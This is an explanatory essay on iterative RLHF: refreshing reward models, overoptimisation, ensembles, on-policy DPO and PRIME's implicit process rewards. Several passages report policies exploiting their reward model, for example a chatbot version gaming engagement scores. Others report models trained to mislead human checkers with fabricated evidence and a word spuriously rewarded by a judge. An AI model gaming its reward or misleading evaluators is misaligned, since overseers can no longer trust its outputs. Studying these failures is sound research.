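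Meta collected far more data for *Llama 2*, about 1.42 million comparisons in weekly batches, for five successive versions of the policy. Meta's own reward models rated the policy above ChatGPT from the third version on. GPT-4, which should be more neutral, rated the final version higher more than 60% of the time. Human raters, on about 4,000 prompts, gave the largest model 36% wins and 31.5% ties against ChatGPT, or 53% wins excluding ties. The prompts differed between these tests, but the difference in results is a reason not to evaluate a policy with the same judge used to train it. The versions also differed in training method, so their progress can't all be credited to fresh labels.

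For the social chatbots, Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement in A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. With the exception, version 12, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. On user conversations, the reward model had scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On internal test conversations, version 12's rate was only 43.7%.

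This was overoptimisation in a production system that had been retraining its judge for months. Fresh labels at the start of a round don't stop the policy from exploiting the judge before the round ends. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 improved engagement again.

Version 12 also used far more emojis, which the team reduced by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. Retraining the judge might not have been enough. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, and the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

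The A/B test is independent of both models, but it measures how much people use a chatbot, so it can't show that the conversations are good for them.

### Why a new pair is worth more than an old one

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. An early policy writes one clear letter and one that doesn't mention the deposit. The judge already gives the clear letter a 98% chance of being preferred. When a labeller chooses it, the gradient on each score has a magnitude of only 0.02, so the judge barely changes.

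Six months later, the policy writes two polished letters, one of which cites a housing law that doesn't exist. The judge gives that letter a 70% chance of being chosen. A labeller looks up the law and chooses the other letter, so the gradient is 0.7, 35 times as large as the earlier one. The correction also affects the policy right away, because the policy now writes letters like these. It no longer writes letters that leave out the deposit, so scoring those more accurately wouldn't change its behavior.

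One reason to keep old pairs in the training data is that they help the judge continue to recognize bad letters. But a fixed dataset's coverage limits how efficiently a policy can learn from it, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons. These are the accuracies on finished conversations, by the date of the latest batch in each model's training data:

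| Latest training batch | Sept 23 batch | Oct 18 batch | Nov 18 batch | Dec 29 batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept 23, 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Oct 18, 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Nov 18, 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Dec 29, 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model did well on batches it had trained on and much worse on later ones. On live chats, the September model's accuracy on later batches was between 50.0% and 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

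The drop may overstate how quickly a judge goes out of date. The product was also changing, so the policy's progress may not be the only cause. It is also unclear from the description whether the test pairs were kept out of training. If they weren't, part of the gap is memorisation. In another experiment, which kept training and test data separate, accuracy on labels from single annotators was about 60%, close to the results for later batches here.

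In a cleaner comparison, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions'. The first policy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth in an A/B test. The prompts contain the chatbot's earlier replies, so they also go out of date as the policy changes.

### Updating after every 64 choices

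With weekly rounds, the judge stays frozen while the policy trains. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, shortens the round to a batch of 64 prompts. The policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm submits two of them for comparison. The reward model takes a small training step on the 64 resulting choices, and then the policy takes a small step using the updated rewards. The next batch then begins without restarting either model.

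The most efficient version also selects which two answers to compare. It adds 100 small networks, each with different random starting weights, to the reward model. Each network predicts which answer will be preferred, and the system submits the pair on which the predictions vary most for labeling. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

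With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched a policy trained on 200,000 in the ordinary way, using a single reward model that learns from the initial policy's answers. Asghari and colleagues also tested periodic retraining, but with 25,600 choices per period. That scheme hadn't retrained by 20,000 choices, so we can infer little from the tenfold reduction in choices about the advantage over frequent conventional rounds.

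A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, simulated all the human choices in these runs. It also measured the final win rates, so the experiment can't detect cases in which the simulator and people would disagree. The simulator chose answers at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, as the reward model being trained assumes, but real labellers' choices follow that pattern less closely.

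Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with ordinary training. Their experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times the size of their data.

Updating this often caused performance to collapse after some number of batches in earlier online algorithms. The reward signal for an answer was $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that people prefer it to the other answer in its pair. If $p$ is 0.8 for the better answer, that answer gets 0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. Asghari and colleagues eliminated the collapse by adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to both signals. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the signals become 0.35 and −0.25, so the policy is pushed toward the better answer harder than it is pushed away from the worse one. They don't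 explain why this works, but lowering an answer's probability has to raise the probability of something else, which may be text that nobody has compared.

### What fresh labels cost

At three minutes per comparison, Llama 2's 1.42 million comparisons would take about 71,000 hours, or a year's work for 35 people. Training also has to wait for the labels. If collecting 64 choices took ten minutes, Asghari's 20,000 choices would mean about 52 hours of waiting, which is manageable only with a crowd of labellers on call. For the social chatbots, the A/B test alone takes a week per version.

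Users' reactions cost less to collect than fresh human labels. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions broadly agreed with the main reward model but worked poorly as rewards. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, and they rarely give one to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer. The team therefore used the predictions to help select samples for imitation, but not as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

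Paid labellers often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. For Llama 2, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest when the two models were closely matched. Fresh pairs from a good policy are often closely matched, so the most useful comparisons can also be the noisiest.

Noise does less damage to training than to measurement. Suppose labellers choose the better answer 70% of the time and the judge's errors are independent of theirs. If the judge's true accuracy is $a$, its measured agreement with them is

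$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

An improvement from 80% to 90% then appears as a rise from 62% to 66%. Nie and colleagues saw a similar effect. Training on single annotators' labels raised a reward model's measured accuracy by about 1 point on test pairs labeled by a single annotator, and by about 4 points on pairs where three annotators agreed.

Labellers also change over time. Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which complicates the comparison between early and late data. Nie and colleagues credit consistent guidelines for keeping new batches from conflicting with old ones. If guidelines change substantially, the accumulated labels contradict each other, and someone has to decide which ones to keep using.

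### When the labeller is wrong too

People can prefer an answer because it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this worse. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to check the results. The checkers had three minutes for each question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for each program.

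After RLHF, the checkers' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers to the questions and by 14 points for programs, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 points, and the share of wrong programs by 18. Wen and colleagues describe models that fabricated evidence and wrote less readable code.

These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept the general argument that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original numbers are no longer a reliable estimate of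 how large the effect is.

Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. On a separate set of comparisons, Anthropic's reward models made their three most confident mistakes by scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer gave the number of US presidential electors as 270, when there are 538. Researchers wrote that answer by hand, so it shows a weakness in the judge more than a habit of the policy.

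Another round may not help, as the tenant's letter shows. A labeller who doesn't look up the invented law may well choose the letter that cites it, and the judge's 70% then goes up. Although this label is fresh and comes from outside both models, it strengthens the mistake, and more labels made the same way would strengthen it further. More time per label can help. For Wen and colleagues' reading questions, three to five people per question produced the answer key, working without a time limit.

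## What do repeated rounds gain, and where do the gains stop?

A round with human labellers can help less than expected because the labels are wrong or because retraining on correct labels isn't enough. Wolf and colleagues isolated the second cause by simulating the labeller, and asked whether repeated rounds eliminate overoptimisation, only postpone it, or bring it back in new forms.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

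The policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, which Wolf and colleagues first fine-tuned on example answers. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the gold score in place of people.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, with eight random seeds for nearly every design. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new judge with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) on those choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it had never trained on.

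In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score at those KL divergences. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

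### Which labels to keep

Wolf and colleagues built the judge's training set in three ways: from only the latest comparisons, from all comparisons so far, or from equal-sized samples of each round, with the total held constant. Using all comparisons so far gave the best gold scores, most visibly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. It was already the best method in the second round.

By the fourth round, the judge that kept everything had four times as much data as the other two. The sampled set had the same mixture of old and new answers, yet it did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. So the advantage of keeping everything probably came mostly from the number of labels. Fresh answers helped as well, because a fourth-round judge with only the latest 1,000 instructions' worth of labels held up much better than the first-round judge, which had just as many. (That design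 had four seeds.)

A useful control would have been a judge trained from the start on four times as many comparisons of the first policy's answers. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance, so Wolf's first judge may have been so weak that almost any extra labels would have helped.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a policy trained against a frozen judge may miss the optimum even with unlimited labels on the initial model's answers. It proposes reweighting the old labels to suit the current policy, which made the judge more accurate on current answers without any new data. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the gains of a new round from labels they already have. But reweighting can't help with an exploit that appears in none of the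 old answers.

Some evidence also supports mixing old and new data. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), the policy did better when the judge trained on both early preference data and comparisons between versions of the policy than when it trained on either alone. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained successive judges on more batches, and accuracy on their pooled comparisons rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for finished conversations and from 57.3% to 65.0% for live chats.

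### Whether old judges are worth keeping

Developers can also combine the judges instead of the data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of doing this: averaging the scores of all the judges so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the judges' weights to make a single model. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest judge alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved considerably, and by the fourth round they nearly matched the results of keeping all the data. These two methods also take more compute to run, since every judge has to score every answer.

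Ensembles had done better in an earlier single-round study. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same 7-billion-parameter labeller and trained five judges on identical data with different random seeds. They tested *best-of-n sampling*, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers without changing the policy's weights. The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

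The difference may come from the judges' training data. Coste's five judges were all trained on the same answers, so averaging could cancel their quirks. Wolf's judges each came from a different round. A first-round judge was never trained on third-round exploits, so including its score in the average can bring back an error that the newest judge has already corrected. Taking the lowest score avoids this if at least one judge scores the exploit low, but it needs scores on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. One judge could score every answer lower than the others do, and its scores alone would then set the reward.

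### Restart the policy or continue from it

Restarting from the fine-tuned model throws away the previous round's policy training. The alternative that saves the most work is to continue from the last policy. Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise that interpolates between the weights at the start and end of the previous round:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

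With $\eta = 1$ this is the same as continuing, and a smaller $\eta$ undoes part of the last round's movement.

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that restarted but sampled the data in the same way improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' failure to falling *entropy*, meaning that after prolonged training the answers varied so little that reinforcement learning had little to select from. Interpolation improved steadily on average, especially with the larger judge, but it couldn't rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly.

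Starting each round from the previous policy worked better for Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024). In *RLHF Workflow*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way over three rounds and saw no loss in performance, while saving half the training time. They measured every policy's drift from a fixed reference, the original fine-tuned model. In Wolf's runs, the KL penalty measured drift from the start of the current round, so a policy that ended one round far from the original model could begin the next with no penalty. Dong and colleagues also used a different training method and a much larger model, so the fixed reference may not be the only reason for their success.

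Training doesn't always fail when the reference moves. Asghari and colleagues' frequent-update algorithm penalises drift from a running average of the policy's own past weights, and with its adjusted reward signals it didn't collapse. Continuing to train may be safer in small steps like these, since new labels arrive before the policy has moved far.

### What the average score hides

The judge's proxy scores and the labeller's gold scores can have the same mean and variance and still disagree about which answers are outstanding. Suppose the labeller gives 50 of 100 answers a score of 1 and the rest −1. The judge gives 10 answers a 3 and the other 90 a score of −1/3. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1, but training against the judge will push the policy hard toward those 10 answers.

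Wolf and colleagues look for such differences with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. They first rescale each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then compute

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two of the judge's scores, $g$ and $g'$ are two gold scores, and $k$ is a similarity function that is 1 for equal numbers and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The result is zero if scores are as similar across the two models as within each one.

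In every round, the discrepancy shrank at first and then grew again as the policy moved further away, and it grew fastest in the first round. So even when the average scores were closer, heavy optimisation still led to answers on which the two models' scores were distributed differently.

But a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee a good judge, because the measure ignores which answer received which score. If the labeller gives three answers 1, 0 and −1 and the judge gives them −1, 0 and 1, the two distributions are identical although the ranking is reversed. In Wolf's own results, judges trained only on the latest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy in the fourth round, but their policies earned lower gold scores than policies whose judges had trained on all the comparisons.

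Ideally, the rounds would end with a judge that stays the same when developers retrain it on the answers of the policy it just trained. Such a judge is *performatively stable*, a term from the theory of predictions that change what they predict. Repeated retraining converges to a stable judge if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the judge changes the distribution of answers only a little. Wolf and colleagues point out that the last condition generally fails, because a small change in the judge can lead PPO to a very different policy. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the rounds will converge.

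### How far the simulation carries

Wolf's KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so a policy at a divergence of 200 lost just 0.02 points of reward. Coste and colleagues found that taking the lowest of five judges' scores, combined with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented overoptimisation without notably reducing performance. A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2 when a quarter of the labels were wrong, which lowered the gold score. A stronger penalty might have removed some of the overoptimisation left after Wolf's fourth round.

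The weak penalty also let the policies move unusually far from their starting points. Dong and colleagues cite an average probability ratio above $e^{25}$ between Anthropic's trained and initial policies, which suggests a KL divergence above 25. In Wolf's experiments, the ways of combining judges were hard to tell apart below a divergence of about 50, and the first-round collapse came at about 200. Divergences aren't strictly comparable between models or answer lengths, but a developer who stops early may never reach the divergences at which repeated rounds made the largest difference.

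The simulated labeller was also easier to learn from than people are, because it applied one fixed scoring function throughout, whereas human labellers disagree with each other and drift over time. Coste's larger gains with noisy labels suggest that noise can change which design is best. Wolf's finding that combining small judges adds little may therefore not hold with human labels.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) that repeated rounds can reinforce the judge's errors, particularly when the judge is too small to represent what people want. A 70-million-parameter judge that imitates a 7-billion-parameter one may be too small in this sense. If so, larger judges might keep improving for more rounds.

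### Fresh answers against a fixed dataset

Most direct comparisons of fresh and fixed data use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities as the reward, so the loss on a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

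In the fixed version, all the pairs exist before training. In the iterative version, the policy writes new answers each round and a labeller ranks them.

Dong and colleagues compared the two on benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. They used 20,000 new prompts per round and paired the best and worst of several answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
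| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| DPO, fixed dataset | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

The same reward model, trained on public preference data, ranked the answers in every round. The gain over fixed data therefore can't have come from a better reward model, so fresh answers are useful even when the reward model doesn't change. The iterative and fixed versions scored within about 1.5 points of each other on tests of mathematics, knowledge and code.

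Dong and colleagues' results also showed signs of a limit. They could push the AlpacaEval score to 44.84, but accuracy on the academic tests then dropped significantly. They released the less heavily optimised model, which they chose with human evaluation.

Later work mostly agrees on the direction of the effect. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds iterative DPO consistently better, but proposes a fixed-data substitute because generating and labelling new answers is expensive. *CroCo* (2026) tests whether it matters which model wrote the answers in the preference pairs. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. When it trained on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. Aya-3B is smaller, but lower answer quality is an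 unlikely explanation because *CroCo* finds the same pattern whichever model supplies the answers.

Removing the judge may lose some of the benefit of online training. Asghari and colleagues found that updating the policy directly from human choices beat training on fixed data but fell well short of their version with a judge. A judge can score answers that nobody has compared. For every 64 labelled prompts, the policy in that version also trains on 64 new prompts that only the judge scores, so each human choice influences more of the training.

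### Does a plateau mean the work is done?

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why fresh answers work better. It depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the current policy's answers represent the differences that matter to the ideal policy. When coverage is poor, most comparisons carry little information about the ideal policy. If the first batch has enough labels, training on it improves the policy's coverage, which makes the next batch more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

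Let $C$ measure how poor the initial coverage is, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable distance from the ideal policy. Ignoring constants, learning from a fixed dataset takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, while on-policy rounds take about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $100C$ labels compared with $2.3C$. The result assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy is of a simple type that can represent the ideal one exactly. $C$ can be enormous if the starting policy almost never writes the right kind of answer, so the first round may need the most labels.

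Wolf's plateau could also mean that the process was converging to the right answer, rather than that it had reached its limit. If every round closes half of the remaining gap, the first four rounds close 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6% of the original gap, and the last of these gains could easily be lost in the variation between seeds. The remaining overoptimisation suggests that Wolf's judges hadn't fully converged, but four rounds are too few to tell whether more would have helped.

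### Correct labels that teach the wrong lesson

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested the recipe that Wolf found most reliable on a larger model, over five rounds and from a deliberately difficult starting policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, for prompts containing "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When answers had otherwise similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

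The ranking was sensible, but only the chosen answer contained the word in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance. The judge learned to reward the word as well as quality, and after PPO nearly every answer contained it.

In each round, Hahm and colleagues then labelled answers to 2,560 new prompts, added them to the earlier data, trained a new judge, and restarted the policy. The word came to dominate the policy's answers just as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then the policy's answers were also improving more slowly.

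The new labels were slow to help because the previous round's best policy used the word in almost every answer. Both answers in a new pair usually contained it, so choosing between them gave no information about whether the word was good. The new pairs mainly diluted the old ones. If none of them repeated the original imbalance, the share of misleading pairs would fall from 41% of the first 5,120 to about 14% by the fifth round. Dilution may not explain the whole change, since in a separate test best-of-n sampling still amplified the word when only 5% of the pairs in the dataset were misleading.

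Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models trained with different settings, and the word still appeared in nearly every answer. All of the judges had learned from the same misleading pairs, so the average included no correct judge.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the word into their policy, and they do not settle whether such links arise in ordinary training. If one does, a labeller can break it by comparing two equally good answers that differ only in the suspect feature. Ordinary rounds include such pairs only if the policy happens to write them.

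## How do online implicit process rewards work?

When a program can check the policy's answers, it can label every rollout almost immediately, so the judge can train at every step. But the program can also supply the reward directly, so it isn't obvious why anyone would add a judge.

The program scores an answer of perhaps a thousand tokens with a single number, so if a solution goes wrong on its fourth line, the score doesn't show where. A process reward model could identify the line, but training one normally requires a label for each step. The usual way to produce these labels automatically is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step and count how many endings are correct. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 generations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get a reward for every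 token using only labels on whole answers.

### A whole-answer reward that splits into tokens

Their judge is an ordinary language model $\pi_\phi$ with no added scoring layer. A reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ starts as an identical copy and stays frozen. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

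$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_{t} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term is one token's reward. It is positive when the judge gives the token a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when the judge gives it a lower one.

Training uses only the label on the whole answer. The judge's predicted probability that the answer is correct is $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$, and the loss is the cross-entropy from the first section. With $\beta = 0.05$, a summed log-ratio of 20 gives a reward of 1. As with a one-point lead in the Bradley–Terry example, the predicted probability is then 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 if the answer is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. Training raises the judge's probabilities for the tokens in a right answer and lowers them for those in a wrong one.

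The label applies equally to every token in an answer, so any difference between tokens can only come from comparing answers. Suppose two solutions share their first three lines, and then one drops a minus sign. Training on the correct solution raises the judge's probabilities for the shared lines, and training on the wrong one lowers them. Over many such pairs, these changes roughly cancel, and only the probabilities of tokens after the split move consistently in one direction.

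This method computes the log-ratio from a separate judge, whereas the DPO loss computes the same ratio from the policy. Yuan and colleagues show that the whole-answer reward can be split into per-token rewards with any loss on the whole-answer reward.

### Why the running total is a forecast

Let $q_t$ be the sum of the token rewards up to token $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\right]$$

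In words, the running total is a kind of average of the final reward, taken over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. The proof is short. The exponential of $r_\phi/\beta$ is just the product of the token ratios. Averaging the last token's ratio over the reference model's choices gives

$$\sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_\phi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = \sum_{a} \pi_\phi(a) = 1$$

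The same happens to the token before it, and so on back to token $t$. The future ratios all average out to 1, which leaves only the ratios fixed by the text so far. A token's reward, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, is therefore how much that token changed the forecast.

The average gives extra weight to the best endings, and how much extra depends on $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the forecast approaches the ordinary mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the reward of the best possible ending. At 0.05 it is close to the best ending. To see how close, imagine a judge that scores every correct answer exactly 1 point above every wrong one, and measure the forecast from the wrong answers' score:

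| Share of the reference model's endings that are correct | Ordinary mean | Forecast with β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A step that cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20% loses only 0.07 points, while a step that then makes success impossible loses 0.92. Token rewards of this kind mostly mark errors that the reference model can't recover from.

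Yuan and colleagues describe the forecast as an exact expectation of the outcome reward. This is true if the outcome reward is the judge's own, but the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the token rewards agree with the judge's score for the whole answer, but not that the score is right, because accuracy has to come from the labels.

The same algebra limits how high the scores can go. Over answers sampled from the reference model, the average ratio $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is exactly 1, so at most one answer in about 485 million ($e^{20}$) has a summed log-ratio of 20 or more. At the start of training, when the policy still closely matches the reference model, a reward of 1 will almost never occur, so the judge has to separate right answers from wrong ones mainly by scoring the wrong ones below zero. This does little harm, because policy updates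 depend on differences between scores.

### How well the judges chose answers

Yuan and colleagues first tested the idea with frozen judges. They trained the judges on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then had each judge pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions by three language models. The judge trained with the DPO loss averaged 50.4% correct, and the one trained with cross-entropy averaged 48.4%. Their own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling continuations, averaged 47.8% and used about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy judge. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the DPO judge.

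The model already had some of this ability before training. A solution chosen at random was correct 39.1% of the time. Choosing solutions by the starting model's log-probabilities raised that to 45.8%, a gain of 6.7 points, which is more than half the gain from the DPO judge.

The best judges were also bad at solving the problems. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got 45.2% on the MATH500 test, but after training as a judge it got 25.8% with the DPO loss and 28.6% with cross-entropy. So the trained judge can't simply replace the policy, even though both can start from the same weights.

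### One pass through PRIME's loop

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, put this kind of judge inside the training loop. They call the scheme PRIME. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned it on 230,000 worked examples, and used copies of the result as policy, judge and reference. Since the judge and the reference are identical at that point, every token reward is zero. One step then goes as follows:

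1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, or 1,024 answers in all.
2. A program checks them. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, and code earns the share of tests it passes.
3. An accuracy filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The judge and the reference model compute their probabilities for the remaining answers, which gives the token rewards with $\beta = 0.05$.
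5. The judge trains on those answers with the cross-entropy loss, using the program's results as labels and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.
6. The training code combines the token rewards from step 4 with the program's results into one advantage for each token.
7. The policy trains on the advantages with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the judge's. The KL coefficient is 0, so nothing penalises drift from the reference.

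The released code keeps only prompts on which 20% to 80% of the answers are correct. With four answers per mathematics problem, this removes problems on which all four are right or all four are wrong, which would give no outcome advantage anyway. The filter also prevents one label from dominating the judge's training data, the kind of imbalance that ruined the online judge in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*.

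The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{s-t}\left[r_\phi(y_s^i) - b^i\right] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

Here $r_o$ is the program's result, $K$ is the number of answers to the prompt, $b^i$ is the average token reward in the other answers, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make distant rewards count for less. The printed formula leaves out the division by length that makes $b^i$ a per-token average, but the GRPO version includes it. If two of four answers are right, the outcome part is 0.67 for every token in a right answer and −0.67 for every token in a wrong one.

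Now suppose a wrong answer contains a slip at token 300 that the judge scores at −0.4. For simplicity, take every other token reward and $b^i$ to be zero and $\gamma$ to be 1. Every token up to and including the slip then has an advantage of −1.07, and every token after it has −0.67. The judge's penalty therefore applies to the correct lines before the slip as well as to the slip itself, but not to the lines after it. The penalty on the earlier lines is offset only on average, when other answers that begin the same way turn out well.

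Wang and colleagues describe a method called PURE, which is motivated by a related concern that adding up future process rewards also adds up the judge's errors, and that a policy can exploit steps with spuriously high rewards. In PRIME, this is less of a concern for the total over a whole answer, because the labels train that total directly, but no label trains the partial sums in the middle.

The policy update uses the clipped loss from PPO. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The update maximises

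$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, clipping removes the gradient from a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by 20%. Clipping is needed because the policy takes four gradient steps on each set of rollouts, so by the second step it differs slightly from the model that generated them.

### What PRIME gained

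The comparison run used the same algorithm, RLOO (named after its leave-one-out average), with the program's results as the only reward. Cui and colleagues tested both policies on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. The fine-tuned starting model averaged 28.8. They report averages of 36.9 for the outcome-only policy and 41.0 for PRIME after 240 steps, and 43.9 for PRIME after 592 steps.

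The 36.9 is too low, or else one of the scores behind it is too high. The outcome-only policy's seven scores are 20.0, 47.0, 73.2, 36.4, 35.4, 28.3 and 26.7, which average 38.1. If the individual scores are right, PRIME's lead at 240 steps is 2.9 points, not 4.1. The averages for the other algorithms they tried are consistent with their scores:

| Algorithm, 240 steps | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
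| --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | 36.9 (scores average 38.1) | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

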